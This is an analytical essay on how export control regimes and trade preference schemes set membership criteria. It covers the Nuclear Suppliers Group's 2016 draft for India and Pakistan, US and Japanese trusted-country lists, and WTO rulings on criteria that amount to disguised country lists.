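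### Nine commitments

The South Korean chair asked Grossi to keep consulting governments after Seoul. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a two-page draft and asked all 48 for comments within six days. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduces its nine commitments for a state outside the NPT:

1. Bring into force a "clear and strict separation" of its civil nuclear facilities, current and future, from the rest.
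2. Declare all current and future civil facilities to the IAEA.
3. Have a safeguards agreement covering the declared facilities, along with any future civil ones that the applicant and the IAEA determine are eligible.
4. Have an additional protocol in force for the civil facilities.
5. Keep items from participating governments, and anything derived from them, out of unsafeguarded facilities and activities.
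6. Commit itself not to conduct any nuclear explosive test.
7. Describe its intentions and policies in support of the test-ban treaty.
8. Support the non-proliferation and disarmament regime, including by working towards the elimination of nuclear weapons.
9. Join a consensus of all the other governments on the merits of any later application from a state outside the NPT.

Commitments 1 to 4 required an applicant to have arrangements in place, while a government could meet the other five largely by making promises. The draft set no condition on an applicant's past exports and did not require either country to sign the test-ban treaty, disarm or stop producing material for weapons.

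The ninth commitment was meant to stop India from entering first and then blocking Pakistan. It would have applied equally if Pakistan had entered first, but existing members, including China, could still have refused anyone. The commitment also relied on India's word, since the group cannot enforce a promise about how a government will vote.

The draft's penalties for violations were also mild. If a participating government tested a weapon or broke its safeguards agreement, the others would begin consultations that could lead to a halt in transfers or to expulsion. The Arms Control Association wanted the halt and the expulsion to be automatic. It pointed to a new agreement that, it said, would automatically suspend Japan's nuclear cooperation with India if India tested a weapon. The Wire describes that agreement more cautiously, saying India acknowledged that Japan reserved a right to suspend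 cooperation.

### Three tests for two applicants

The table compares the two states at about the time they applied, using details from Qutab, The Wire, Arms Control Today and the US government records on India's separation plan.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Never joined | Never joined |
| Test-ban treaty | Not signed; unilateral moratorium on tests | Not signed; unilateral moratorium on tests |
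| Civil–military separation | Plan published in 2006; eight power reactors and the breeder reactors left outside safeguards | No separation plan submitted to the IAEA; safeguards agreed facility by facility |
| Additional protocol | Yes, for civil facilities only and narrow in scope | None |
| Export controls | National controls in place; adherence declared May 2016 | National controls in place; adherence declared May 2016 |
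| Proliferation record | Mostly good since 1974; US sanctions on two scientists in 2004 | Smuggling network supplied nuclear technology abroad until 2003 |
| Exemption from full-scope safeguards | Since 2008 | None |

Three possible tests give three different results. Goldschmidt's conditions can serve as the strict test and Grossi's draft as the middle one. The third is a simplified test based only on a country's current export control law and its declared adherence to the guidelines.

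| Test | India | Pakistan | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt's fourteen conditions | Fails | Fails | Neither has signed the test-ban treaty |
| Grossi's nine commitments | Passes if it promises not to test | Fails until it completes the safeguards steps | India took most of those steps to get its exemption |
| Current export controls alone | Passes | Passes on paper | Both have laws and have declared adherence |

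Both states would fail the strict test because it requires things that both have refused. India would also fail the test's inspection condition, which Goldschmidt acknowledged went beyond anything India had accepted. Pakistan would have had difficulty with talks on ending the production of fissile material, which Balachandran says it had blocked at the UN-backed Conference on Disarmament for more than a decade.

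Whether India qualifies under the Grossi draft depends on how strictly one reads "clear and strict separation". The Wire treats India as having already met the safeguards conditions. Qutab disputes this, arguing that the power reactors left outside inspection are in effect a third category, civilian in name but available to the weapons programme. He cites an estimate that India's prototype breeder reactor could produce up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for 35 warheads. Balachandran replies that the United States has also used grid-connected reactors for military purposes, in particular to make tritium for weapons. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it does not show that India's civil and military programmes are separate.

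Pakistan did not meet the draft criteria, but it could have done so without giving up its weapons. The South Asian Voices article making Pakistan's case predicted that it would have few objections to an additional protocol, and said its civil and military programmes already operated separately. Pakistan had told the IAEA that it would accept safeguards on all existing and future civil facilities. Qutab also thought a formal separation plan should not be a problem if the criteria required one. At least on membership, the draft therefore gave India a head start but did not exclude Pakistan outright.

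The export control test would admit both only if it ignored the past. Another South Asian Voices article, which doubts that criteria would help Pakistan, cites transfers of nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and says that Pakistan needs to enforce its controls better. If the test required a clean record over a set number of years, a ten-year period counted back from 2016 would exclude the smuggling network, which operated until 2003. A twenty-year period would include it, along with the US sanctions on two Indian scientists in 2004. Governments would then have to decide whether the actions of individuals counted against their country, and Pakistan had more to explain. Neither period is obviously correct, and anyone choosing one in 2016 would have known which applicant it helped.

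The best test therefore depends on what membership is meant to achieve. Hibbs reports one member's estimate from 2011 that 110 countries could supply dual-use items on the group's list, more than half of them outside the group. If the aim is to get every capable supplier to follow the guidelines, a test of export controls makes sense, and both countries have a plausible case. If membership is also meant to uphold the NPT, governments should ask for something comparable to the treaty's obligations, and both countries fall well short. The Grossi draft was meant to serve both purposes, and its compromise was close to the bargain the group had already made with India.

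### Did the draft favour India?

Pakistan's foreign ministry called the reported reuse of India's exemption terms "clearly discriminatory" without having seen the draft, according to Arms Control Today. Qutab's comparison of the two texts largely supports the complaint. He finds close matches on separating facilities, declaring them to the IAEA, adopting an additional protocol and refraining from tests. India had made most of these commitments in 2008, so by 2016 it could present them as fulfilled.

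Pakistan's stronger objection was that, even after it joined, the rule on full-scope safeguards would bar other members from selling it reactors unless it got a separate exemption. The ninth commitment covered only membership applications, so India, once a member, could have accepted Pakistan and then blocked the exemption. Zahir Kazmi, a Pakistani official, told Qutab that separating the two decisions was "inherently discriminatory". If both countries had made the same commitments and only one could import, his objection would be hard to answer on non-proliferation grounds alone.

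The Arms Control Association agreed that India could be admitted on the strength of steps it had already taken while Pakistan was left in a different position. But its main criticism was that the draft's requirements were too weak for both countries. Every existing member had signed the test-ban treaty, and the association wanted new members to have to sign it too. Neither India nor Pakistan had signed, so this condition would have made admission harder for both. Sial, the Pakistani analyst who had argued for common criteria, also wanted a demanding standard. She expected her country to do well under it, citing an international index that rated Pakistan's nuclear security above India's. Nuclear security is relevant to membership, but it does not show how a country will control its exports.

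India's supporters answered that its record had earned it entry. Balachandran cites India's compliance with the terms of the 2008 exemption. He also notes that India had accepted some obligations that not all members had, pointing to the additional protocol, which some members rejected, and to India's permanent safeguards.

India also had something to lose from new criteria. A former Indian foreign secretary, quoted by Balachandran, feared that negotiating criteria could reopen the conditions of the exemption, and advised India to protect what it had even if that meant forgoing membership. IDSA was blunter and treated calls for criteria as a way to either impose extra demands on India or bring in Pakistan. It thought the group would damage its own credibility by legitimising China's reactor sales to Pakistan in this way.

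Balachandran was willing to consider additions, provided they did not require India to stop producing fissile material, adopt a practice that some members did not follow, or harm its own security. A demand to sign the test-ban treaty would meet the second condition, because all the members had signed it, but India could still reject it on security grounds. Even Grossi's milder commitment was a problem because, according to The Wire, India had always resisted presenting its moratorium as a promise made in return for something else. The draft asked India to turn a voluntary policy into a condition of membership, so the Arms Control Association was not quite right that it asked India for nothing new.

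Criteria between the strict and weak versions were possible. Qutab suggests, among other options, that India and Pakistan could sign the test-ban treaty together or conclude a regional test ban. Either arrangement would address the concern that one country might bind itself while its rival stayed free to test. But it would also let each country block the other from qualifying, a serious drawback for criteria meant to reward a country for its own conduct.

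### Criteria in a group that decides by consensus

South Asian Voices uses Kazakhstan's bid to join the Australia Group to show the limits of criteria under a consensus rule. The group, which covers chemical and biological exports, does have entry criteria. Kazakhstan claimed to meet them all but still faced opposition, and the criteria had not settled who would judge whether a candidate met them. According to a leaked 2009 US note, Kazakhstan had not resolved questions about its declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

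The example also suggests one way criteria can help. The American objection concerned a specific matter that Kazakhstan could try to correct, whereas India could do little about a Chinese objection to its partnership with the United States. Published criteria would make it harder for China to give a different reason in public, though it could still vote no because of that partnership. This gain is modest and depends on other governments being willing to challenge a pretext.

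The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule blocked the criteria before anyone could apply them. The governments discussed Grossi's draft at an informal meeting in Vienna in mid-December 2016 but did not adopt it. South Asian Voices lists Turkey, New Zealand, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Belarus, Italy and Switzerland among the draft's reported opponents. It also reports a belief that Grossi had not consulted China, though this fits poorly with his request for comments from all 48 governments. Because each government could block the criteria as easily as an applicant, any government that expected them to favour the wrong country had a reason to stop them early.

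Meeting the treaty factor does not guarantee quick entry either. Qutab reports that Jordan and Namibia, both parties to the NPT, were also seeking membership, and that the group considered such candidates under the ordinary five factors. Both still appear on the group's list of outside adherents. Their cases make it difficult to blame the delay over India and Pakistan entirely on the lack of special criteria, though they do not show that any government vetoed Jordan or Namibia.

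### The applications in 2026

The group was still discussing states outside the NPT at its 2017 and 2018 plenaries, and in 2019 Qutab did not expect a decision soon. Balachandran had wrongly forecast in 2016 that India's application would be received favourably at the next plenary. Neither country has since become a member. India joined three other export control regimes in the meantime, but this did not end the deadlock in the nuclear one.

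Countries continue to endorse India's bid for membership. Slovakia did so in June 2026, and Australia restated its strong support on 9 July, according to ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026). On the same day, Australia and India completed the arrangements for long-term uranium exports to India under IAEA safeguards. India can make such deals under its 2008 exemption, so it loses little trade by staying outside, though it has no vote on the rules and lacks some of the status it wants.

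Pakistan is still outside the group and has no exemption. It signed another facility-specific safeguards agreement in September 2026, according to a South Asian Voices article on the country's nuclear energy plans. Such an agreement opens a specific civil site to inspectors but does not separate the whole civil programme from the military one, which Grossi's draft would have required.

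## How do other control regimes decide whom to trust?

While the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was deadlocked over India's application, three similar supplier groups admitted India within nineteen months. India had the same export control system throughout, so the different results must be largely due to how the groups choose their members. Other regimes differ more widely. The treaty banning chemical weapons opens trade in the most dangerous listed chemicals to any country that joins, while Japan keeps a list of trusted destinations and once removed a country that belonged to every supplier group. The same four questions apply to all these regimes: whether the criteria are public, who decides if a country meets them, whether meeting them is enough, and whether a country can lose its place.

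### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it has no class of states that may keep the weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, with stricter rules for those that pose more risk. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and that have few or no peaceful uses, according to *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the OPCW, which administers the convention. Each party, whatever the size of its chemical industry, may produce no more than one tonne of these chemicals a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time.

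The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a party to the convention to send Schedule 1 chemicals abroad only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It also bars parties from producing, keeping or using these chemicals on the territory of a state outside the convention, so a government cannot avoid the transfer rule by setting up a laboratory there.

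An exporter can check treaty records to see whether a country is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, without assessing the country's foreign policy or customs service. Any state can qualify by joining, which means accepting the ban on chemical weapons. India and Pakistan have both joined, though neither has joined the NPT.

Membership, however, proves little about a particular buyer. As the transfer rule is written, a party that cheats stays eligible until it leaves the convention. The limits on purpose and quantity reduce the harm such a state could do with legal purchases. A simple test is also easier to accept where there is little legitimate trade to regulate, and relatively few industrial sites use Schedule 1 chemicals. The contents list on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows that the annex has a separate section on Schedule 3 transfers to states outside the convention.

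### Three supplier groups that admitted India

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) admitted India on 27 June 2016. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, admitted it on 7 December 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, on 19 January 2018. The dates come from a US rule in the Federal Register (2018), the government's official journal. All three groups decide by consensus, as the NSG does.

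The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) publishes membership factors that mostly resemble the NSG's. Partners consider whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, has shown a lasting commitment to them, has a legal export control system that implements the regime's guidelines, and enforces it effectively. The factors do not include NPT membership. Partners also investigate candidates more actively than one would expect from the NSG's list of factors. According to the MTCR, teams from four partner governments visit the candidate's capital, and the chair holds talks with its officials. The regime has no observer status, so a candidate cannot take part in meetings while it waits.

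India could meet these factors without giving up any missiles. It had been aligning its controls with the regime since its 2005 joint statement with the United States, according to PRIO's *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*. India had also helped negotiate the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code on ballistic missiles, but had not subscribed to it. It announced that it had done so on 2 June 2016, less than four weeks before the regime admitted it. India had no similarly easy step to offer the nuclear group.

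China's absence also helped India. The Diplomat (2016) noted that China, which was accused of blocking India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, was not in the missile regime. China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group either.

But China cannot be the whole explanation. Eight governments reportedly opposed the NSG's draft membership criteria in December 2016. All except Belarus were partners in the missile regime and had agreed to India's entry into it six months earlier. Some of these seven may have opposed the draft because they wanted stricter criteria or none, not because they opposed India. Still, their positions suggest that they were more comfortable with India as a missile partner than with relaxing the NPT condition in the nuclear group. India probably succeeded in other regimes because China, which would likely have blocked it, was not a member,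 and the governments that were members had less reason to block it.

American sponsorship was a third advantage. A critical article in South Asian Voices argues that a country as conscious of its status as India would not have applied to the missile regime without an assurance of admission. On that view, the real decision came before the application, and the published factors mattered less than US lobbying. The article offers no direct evidence of an assurance, but MTCR's *Chairs' statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016) is consistent with one, since it says that members had discussed the question for years before offering membership.

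Meeting the factors does not guarantee membership. Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia apply EU export controls, yet the missile regime lists them only as non-member adherents. Experts cited by the Arms Control Association thought India joined the other regimes partly to strengthen its case for joining the NSG, but it has not yet been admitted.

In all these groups, existing members judge the candidates. Only Wassenaar has a permanent secretariat, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, so the groups have few staff of their own who could assess a candidate independently.

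### The 2024 exception for equivalent controls

Supplier groups also need consensus to change their control lists. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes most US export rules, acted without that consensus and imposed new licence requirements on certain quantum computers, chipmaking technology and other advanced items. The relevant supplier group did not yet control these items, though BIS said it would seek to have them added to the group's list.

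The requirements applied worldwide, but the same rule created an exception for countries that "have implemented equivalent technical controls", in the words of the official abstract in the Federal Register (2024). Its name is License Exception Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. It works in four steps:

1. BIS places an item under control.
2. Another government adopts an equivalent control on that item in its own law.
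3. BIS enters the country beside the item in a published table.
4. Exporters may then send the item to that country without applying for an individual licence.

The exception also covers shipments among eligible countries, as JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* explains. A country may qualify for one item but not another, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*.

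The table lists countries that meet a criterion, and that criterion is closely related to the risk of diversion. If Finland controls a quantum component in the same way as the United States, a Finnish buyer needs its own government's permission before sending the component on, so the United States has less reason to require a license for the first sale. A general reputation for friendliness would not stop the buyer from re-exporting it.

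The rule took effect on 6 September 2024, and on 17 September BIS added Denmark and Finland to the table and changed Japan's entries to match the controls these countries had put in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) estimates that the update would spare exporters about 50 submissions. That is a small reduction, but adding the two countries took only 11 days from the rule's effective date and needed only one government's agreement.

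BIS alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent. It said it aimed to harmonise controls with "like-minded countries", which is narrower than the criterion itself. It had also discussed the controls with foreign partners before publishing them, so governments in those talks could prepare their own laws in time. A country outside the talks could copy the controls afterwards, but would still depend on BIS to add it to the table.

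Exporters to countries without equivalent controls had to apply for a licence, and BIS used lists of countries to assess those applications. It would presume approval for countries in one group, presume denial for others such as China and Russia, and judge the rest case by case. It also allowed some existing work on an advanced transistor design to continue in two groups of favoured countries. The law firm Dorsey (2024) saw the exception as a possible turn from the traditional supplier regimes towards "plurilateral" controls, which are adopted by a smaller set of countries that agree on them.

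### US Country Groups and India's place in them

The groups that the 2024 rule fell back on are part of a standing table in US export regulations. Each column has a letter and number, and a country can be in several columns. Other rules refer to a column instead of listing its countries, as the US chip rule of November 2026 does. The columns of Group A are as they stood in August 2018.

| Country Group | Basis for placing a country in it |
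|---|---|
| A:1 | Member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine |
| A:2 | Member of the missile regime |
| A:3 | Member of the Australia Group |
| A:4 | Member of the NSG, except China |
| A:5 and A:6 | US decision to allow wider (A:5) or narrower (A:6) use of a licence exception for strategic trade |
| D:1 to D:4 | US concern about national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile exports |
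| D:5 | US arms embargo |
| E:1 and E:2 | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral US embargo |

The first four columns mostly follow membership in the supplier groups, but the United States makes its own exceptions. It can deny China and Russia the matching status in American law, even though it cannot by itself expel China from the NSG or Russia from Wassenaar. The columns also allow finer distinctions than a single ranking would. For example, Taiwan is in both A:6 and D:3, the column for chemical and biological concerns, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is a "White Country"?*, an article for a Japanese compliance software company.

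A:5 is the most favourable country group in US export controls. Exporters can send its members many sensitive items under a general authorisation, without applying for a licence for each sale. On 3 August 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved India from A:6 to A:5, making it the 37th country in the group, and also added it to A:1. BIS left India's cell in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) column empty and still required licences for certain exports to India for nuclear non-proliferation reasons. The United States therefore gave India the general status of a close partner but kept part of the nuclear restriction.

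To justify the move, the rule cited India's membership of three of the four supplier groups and its status as a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States. Another country could work towards the same memberships, but the United States recognised the partner status in a joint statement with India in June 2016, so a country cannot earn it by meeting a published standard. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, quoted by Hughes Hubbard (2018), another law firm, added the commercial reason that American companies could sell a wider range of products to Indian customers more efficiently.

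BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment beforehand, saying that delay would undermine its foreign policy aims. Its stated aims included strengthening the partnership with India and helping India join the NSG. But a country such as Brazil or Indonesia could not tell from this explanation what it had to do to join A:5, because membership of three supplier groups might be enough only for a defence partner.

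### South Korea's removal from Japan's list

Japan lists its trusted destinations in a table attached to its Export Trade Control Order. People long called them "white countries", and the trade ministry, METI, renamed them Group A in August 2019. Exporters can use a general bulk licence to send less sensitive listed goods to these countries. Unlisted goods sent there are also largely exempt from the end-use controls that apply elsewhere.

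According to Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a country on Japan's list had to be party to the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, such as the NPT, belong to all the multilateral export control regimes and have its own end-use controls. India does not meet the first two conditions and is not on the list, although the United States has included it in A:5 since 2018. Turkey belongs to the NPT and all four supplier groups but is still not among the 27 countries that Hamamoto names. METI also expects listed countries to implement their controls rigorously, which leaves METI to judge how rigorous they are.

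South Korea joined the list in 2004 and was its only Asian member. On 1 July 2019 METI announced it would remove South Korea. Three days later it began requiring individual licences for South Korean purchases of three materials used to make chips and displays: photoresists, fluorinated polyimides and hydrogen fluoride. The removal took effect on 28 August. South Korea was the first country Japan had dropped, according to Inquirer's *Japan ramps up row with South Korea, removing favored export status*.

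METI said its two main reasons were that trust between the two countries had been "severely undermined" and that cases of inadequate management had come to light in exports to South Korea. It declined to describe the cases because they concerned individual companies' trade. It also complained that South Korea had not held the talks between licensing authorities that Japan had requested.

CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental body that broadly defends the decision, tries to reconstruct METI's reasoning in *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019). It cites 156 illegal exports that South Korean authorities had detected, 70 of them involving items on the Australia Group's lists, and press reports that South Korean firms had sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their factories in China in 2018, some of it from Japan. South Korea had licensed those shipments,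 but CISTEC argues that the Japanese licences covered use in South Korea only.

These are legitimate subjects for an export control authority, but they are weaker evidence that South Korea no longer met Japan's standard. A country that detects 156 violations may have a serious smuggling problem, or it may be better at catching smugglers. CISTEC could only assume that the cases were connected with METI's decision.

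South Korea saw the measures as retaliation in a dispute over forced labour. In 2018 its Supreme Court had ordered two Japanese companies to compensate wartime workers, and Tokyo said the ruling violated international law, according to Reuters. METI denied any "trade retaliation" in a statement reposted by Embassy News. But Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, had already made it harder to separate the controls from the dispute. He defended them on security grounds, then told reporters that talks with South Korea at the G20 summit had produced no "satisfactory solutions" and had damaged mutual trust, Associated Press (2019) reported. The conditions Takayama describes do not include trust between leaders.

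Japan may have had real concerns about diversion, and the court ruling may still have prompted it to act when it did. METI kept its evidence secret, so outsiders could not tell how much each motive contributed.

South Korea responded with a similar measure. Its list had two tiers, and in August 2019 it announced a third, for countries that belonged to all four supplier groups but did not run their controls in line with "international export control principles". South Korea put Japan in the new tier, as The Korea Times' *S. Korea removes Japan from list of trusted trading partners* (2019) and DW's *South Korea to drop Japan's trade status in tit-for-tat move* (2019) reported. The category was worded generally, but its timing strongly suggests that officials designed it for Japan.

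The direct economic effect was smaller than the political one. Exporters could no longer use the general bulk licence for South Korea, but those with stricter internal controls could still use another bulk licence for most listed goods. Japan approved several applications for the three restricted materials within about 90 days, some much faster. According to CISTEC, a senior South Korean presidential adviser said in October 2019 that there was no confirmed case of direct damage to the economy. South Korea still spent money on domestic substitutes and brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization over the three materials, though not over its removal from the list.

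The dispute ended as relations improved. In March 2023, Japan relaxed its controls on the three materials around the time of a leaders' summit, and South Korea planned to withdraw its complaint, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials... South Korea "Withdraws WTO Complaint"*. South Korea restored Japan to its own list in April. Japan returned South Korea to Group A on 21 July, almost four years after removing it.

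METI justified South Korea's return on technical grounds. Its *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023) said that officials had strictly verified South Korea's licensing authority, rules and enforcement during talks in April, and had found them as effective as Japan's. This explanation was more specific than the one Japan had given for removing South Korea. But the talks had resumed only after relations between the two governments improved, so the timing may have been political even if the finding was accurate.

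The two ministries also agreed on how to handle future disputes. Under a memorandum described in METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), they will meet regularly, and if either discovers an inappropriate situation, they will promptly hold talks before taking action, which may include changing their rules. This gives a country a chance to answer concerns before it loses its status, but provides no independent judge if the two sides still disagree.

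Hamamoto reports that from October 2025, Japan's METI can require a licence even for unlisted goods going to a Group A country if it notifies the exporter of a risk of diversion. Officials can now stop a suspicious shipment to South Korea, or to any other trusted country, without reconsidering that country's status.

### Who judges, and who can lose access

A single government can change a country's status quickly. BIS added two countries to its equivalent-controls table within days of the rule taking effect, and Japan removed South Korea from its list in under two months. The supplier groups decide by consensus, which slows admission but protects members from suddenly losing their status over a dispute with one government.

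Being able to check why a state lost its status therefore matters more than whether the state can lose it. Under the equivalent-controls exception, a country that repealed its control would no longer qualify, and anyone could confirm this by comparing the two laws. Japan, by contrast, removed South Korea from its list over incidents that it would not describe.

| Design | Is the test public? | Who judges? | Is passing enough? | Can a state lose its place? |
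|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Yes: treaty membership and a permitted purpose | Membership is a matter of record; the supplier's government checks the purpose | It makes a transfer lawful, but no one has to sell | By leaving the convention |
| Missile, conventional-arms and chemical-biological groups | In part: broad factors | Existing members, by consensus | No | Rarely in practice, since removal would need consensus |
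| US exception for equivalent controls | Yes, though BIS interprets "equivalent" | BIS | Only once BIS enters the country in its table | Yes, item by item |
| US Country Group A:5 | No general test; reasons given for India | US government | No test to pass | Yes, by a US rule change |
| Japan's Group A | In part: treaty and regime membership, plus rigorous controls | Japanese government | No | Yes: South Korea, 2019 to 2023 |

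## When is a criterion a country list in disguise?

In 2019, South Korea created an export category for countries that ran their controls badly and put Japan in it. Trade lawyers have dealt with such rules for more than a century. Trade treaties often oblige a government to treat its partners equally, so a government that wants to favour or punish one partner has a reason to describe it instead of naming it.

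### The mountain cattle of 1904

This obligation usually takes the form of most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a country pays the lowest duty its partner charges anyone. The British government explained in a parliamentary answer that Germany's treaties had modified German duties for countries with this status (Hansard, 1903). Germany then drew up a new tariff and agreed changes to it with seven states, which are listed in Hansard (1905). One was Switzerland, whose treaty dates to 1904 (Ott, 1930, *Die öffentlich-rechtlichen Regelungen der deutsch-schweizerischen Handelsbeziehungen*).

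Germany lowered its duty on Swiss cattle in that treaty, but a reduction for all cattle would have extended to every most-favoured-nation partner. As trade-law textbooks usually give the wording, the lower rate applied to brown or dappled mountain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that grazed for at least a month each year at 800 metres or higher. The description did not name Switzerland. Cattle reared in the Austrian Alps could also have qualified, but cattle reared in Denmark could not, because the country's highest hill is about 170 metres.

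In February 1906 the New Zealand Herald (digitised by Papers Past) reported that Germany had multiplied its tariff classes to narrow the most-favoured-nation clause, from which Britain would otherwise have benefited.

Breed would have been enough to separate mountain cattle from lowland cattle, had Germany argued that they were different products. A much later European tariff quota, for 710 cows and heifers at a 6% duty, listed the mountain breeds it covered and did not mention pasture. A customs officer can recognise a breed but cannot see how high a cow has grazed, so the altitude condition identified an animal's origin better than its type.

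In *Canada – Autos* (2000), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that most-favoured-nation treatment forbids discrimination in fact as well as in law. Canada had exempted certain carmakers from import duty without naming any country of origin. But it had closed the list of eligible firms in 1989, and those firms imported mainly from their own affiliates, so in practice the exemption went to cars from a few countries.

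### India's case against a list of twelve

The most important ruling on closed lists came in a case India brought against the tariffs of the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO. Pakistan was on the losing side. *Conditions for the Granting of Tariff Preferences to Developing Countries*, a case page from the US trade representative's office, dates India's first request to 5 March 2002.

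A 1979 decision called the Enabling Clause lets rich countries depart from most-favoured-nation treatment by charging developing countries lower duties, provided the preferences are "non-discriminatory". India received the general European preferences, but eleven Latin American countries and Pakistan received more under special arrangements to combat drug production and trafficking. On many products those twelve countries paid no duty, while India paid a reduced rate or the full one.

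In *European Communities* (2004), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may treat developing countries differently according to their needs, as long as identical treatment is available to all that are similarly situated. India had argued that "non-discriminatory" meant the same preferences for every developing country, and the panel that first heard the case had largely agreed.

The drug arrangements might have been upheld under this reading. The European Communities claimed that it had chosen the twelve countries only for their development needs and had included every country similarly affected by drugs, but it had to prove this and could not.

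The Appellate Body found that a thirteenth country could join only if European legislators amended the regulation. The European Communities admitted that its criteria were "not contained in a public document". There was also no procedure for removing a country, even one that no longer had a drug problem. The European Communities had also weakened its case in October 2001, when it asked the WTO for a waiver on the ground that the arrangements were available only to the named countries.

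The judges contrasted this with two other schemes in the same regulation, which rewarded labour and environmental standards. Both had published criteria and a procedure for applying. India had challenged them too, but dropped those claims and reserved the right to bring them later.

The Appellate Body reasoned that no one could tell whether Europe's criteria were discriminatory, because Europe had not published them. It did not decide whether Pakistan's drug problem was worse than India's. Many observers suspected that Europe had included Pakistan because it backed the American campaign in Afghanistan after September 2001. Published criteria would have given them a way to check that suspicion.

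The ruling required a government to publish criteria, but it did not settle how closely a criterion must fit its purpose, so Europe could still try to write a condition that suited the countries it had in mind.

### From twelve names to one percentage

The European Communities replaced the drug arrangements in 2005 with a scheme called GSP+. To qualify, countries had to ratify and implement 27 international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. They also had to be economically vulnerable, meaning that a few product groups dominated their exports to Europe and that each supplied less than 1% of all European imports under the wider preference scheme. Pakistan did not qualify because its share was above 1%.

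At first a country also had to apply by a fixed date. A Cambridge law scholar argued in *The WTO legality of the EU's GSP+ arrangement* (2008) that this deadline repeated the closed-list problem that had been fatal to the earlier scheme. A country that met every condition the day after the deadline was excluded just as if it had been left off a list. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, later accepted the practical point. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2011), it complained that entry windows opened only once every 18 months and proposed letting countries apply at any time.

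According to the same document, officials considered raising the ceiling from 1% to 2% and calculated that, on then-current figures, this would also let Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine pass. They also considered abolishing the vulnerability test and adding conventions, which they expected to bring in Namibia and Nigeria as well. The European Commission cautioned that the final result would depend on newer trade data.

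European legislators set the threshold at 2%. In November 2012, *Strings attached* (Rana 2012) told Pakistani readers that their country could now apply for duty-free access from 2014, but would have to prove it was serious about human rights. Pakistan entered the scheme in 2014. By 2023 it was the largest user, according to the Pakistan Business Council's *Risks to Pakistan’s Market Access to The European Union (EU)*. The Pakistani organisation IPD puts the duty that Pakistan's exporters avoided in 2024 at €732 million.

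The EU probably raised the ceiling partly for Pakistan. In September 2010, after severe floods there and eight months before the Commission published its options, EU leaders committed to making the country eligible for GSP+ in 2014 if it met the criteria. But the 2% ceiling also admitted countries that had nothing to do with the floods, and Pakistan still had to meet the other conditions, so the criterion was not purely tailored to Pakistan. The Commission also argued more generally that relaxing the test would lead more countries to ratify the conventions, because more could benefit from doing so.

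Later increases in the ceiling had a different purpose. A country's share is its exports to the EU divided by those of all beneficiaries, so it rises when other countries leave the scheme.

| Year | Ceiling on import share | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1% | First GSP+ rules |
| 2014 | 2% | Deliberate relaxation |
| 2015 | 6.5% | China, by far the largest exporter, left the pool |
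| 2019 | 7.4% | Imports from the remaining pool were 12.2% smaller |
| 2026 regulation | None | Easier entry for countries leaving the least-developed category |

In 2019 officials raised the ceiling from 6.5% to 7.4% by dividing it by the fraction of the pool that remained (6.5 ÷ 0.878 = 7.4). The European Union described this as keeping the threshold's weight proportionally the same. Without the change, the share of a country selling as much as before would have grown by about 14%, and the country might have failed the criterion because its competitors had left the pool. The EU intended the increase from 1% to 2% as a relaxation, but not the much larger increase from 2% to 6.5%. Anyone judging a threshold therefore needs to know what it is a percentage of.

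### The rules adopted in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395*, adopted in June 2026, abolishes the ceiling. A country now counts as vulnerable if its seven largest product groups make up more than 75% of its exports to the EU under the scheme. The stated aim is to help countries leaving the UN's least-developed category. Bangladesh, a large clothing exporter, is an obvious beneficiary, because the old ceiling would probably have excluded it once it left that category.

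India's size no longer rules it out of GSP+ either. It sells so much to Europe that the EU suspended its ordinary preferences on several products from 2023, according to the Council of the EU. To enter GSP+, it would still have to have concentrated exports and ratify all 32 conventions now required.

Applicants must submit a plan of action for carrying out the conventions and accept monitoring. The European Union must publish its grounds before it withdraws a country's preferences for breaking these undertakings, and then give the country up to three months to respond. The Commission then has three months to decide, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after that decision. The country bears the heavy burden of proof, but it knows what it is accused of, unlike South Korea in its dispute with Japan.

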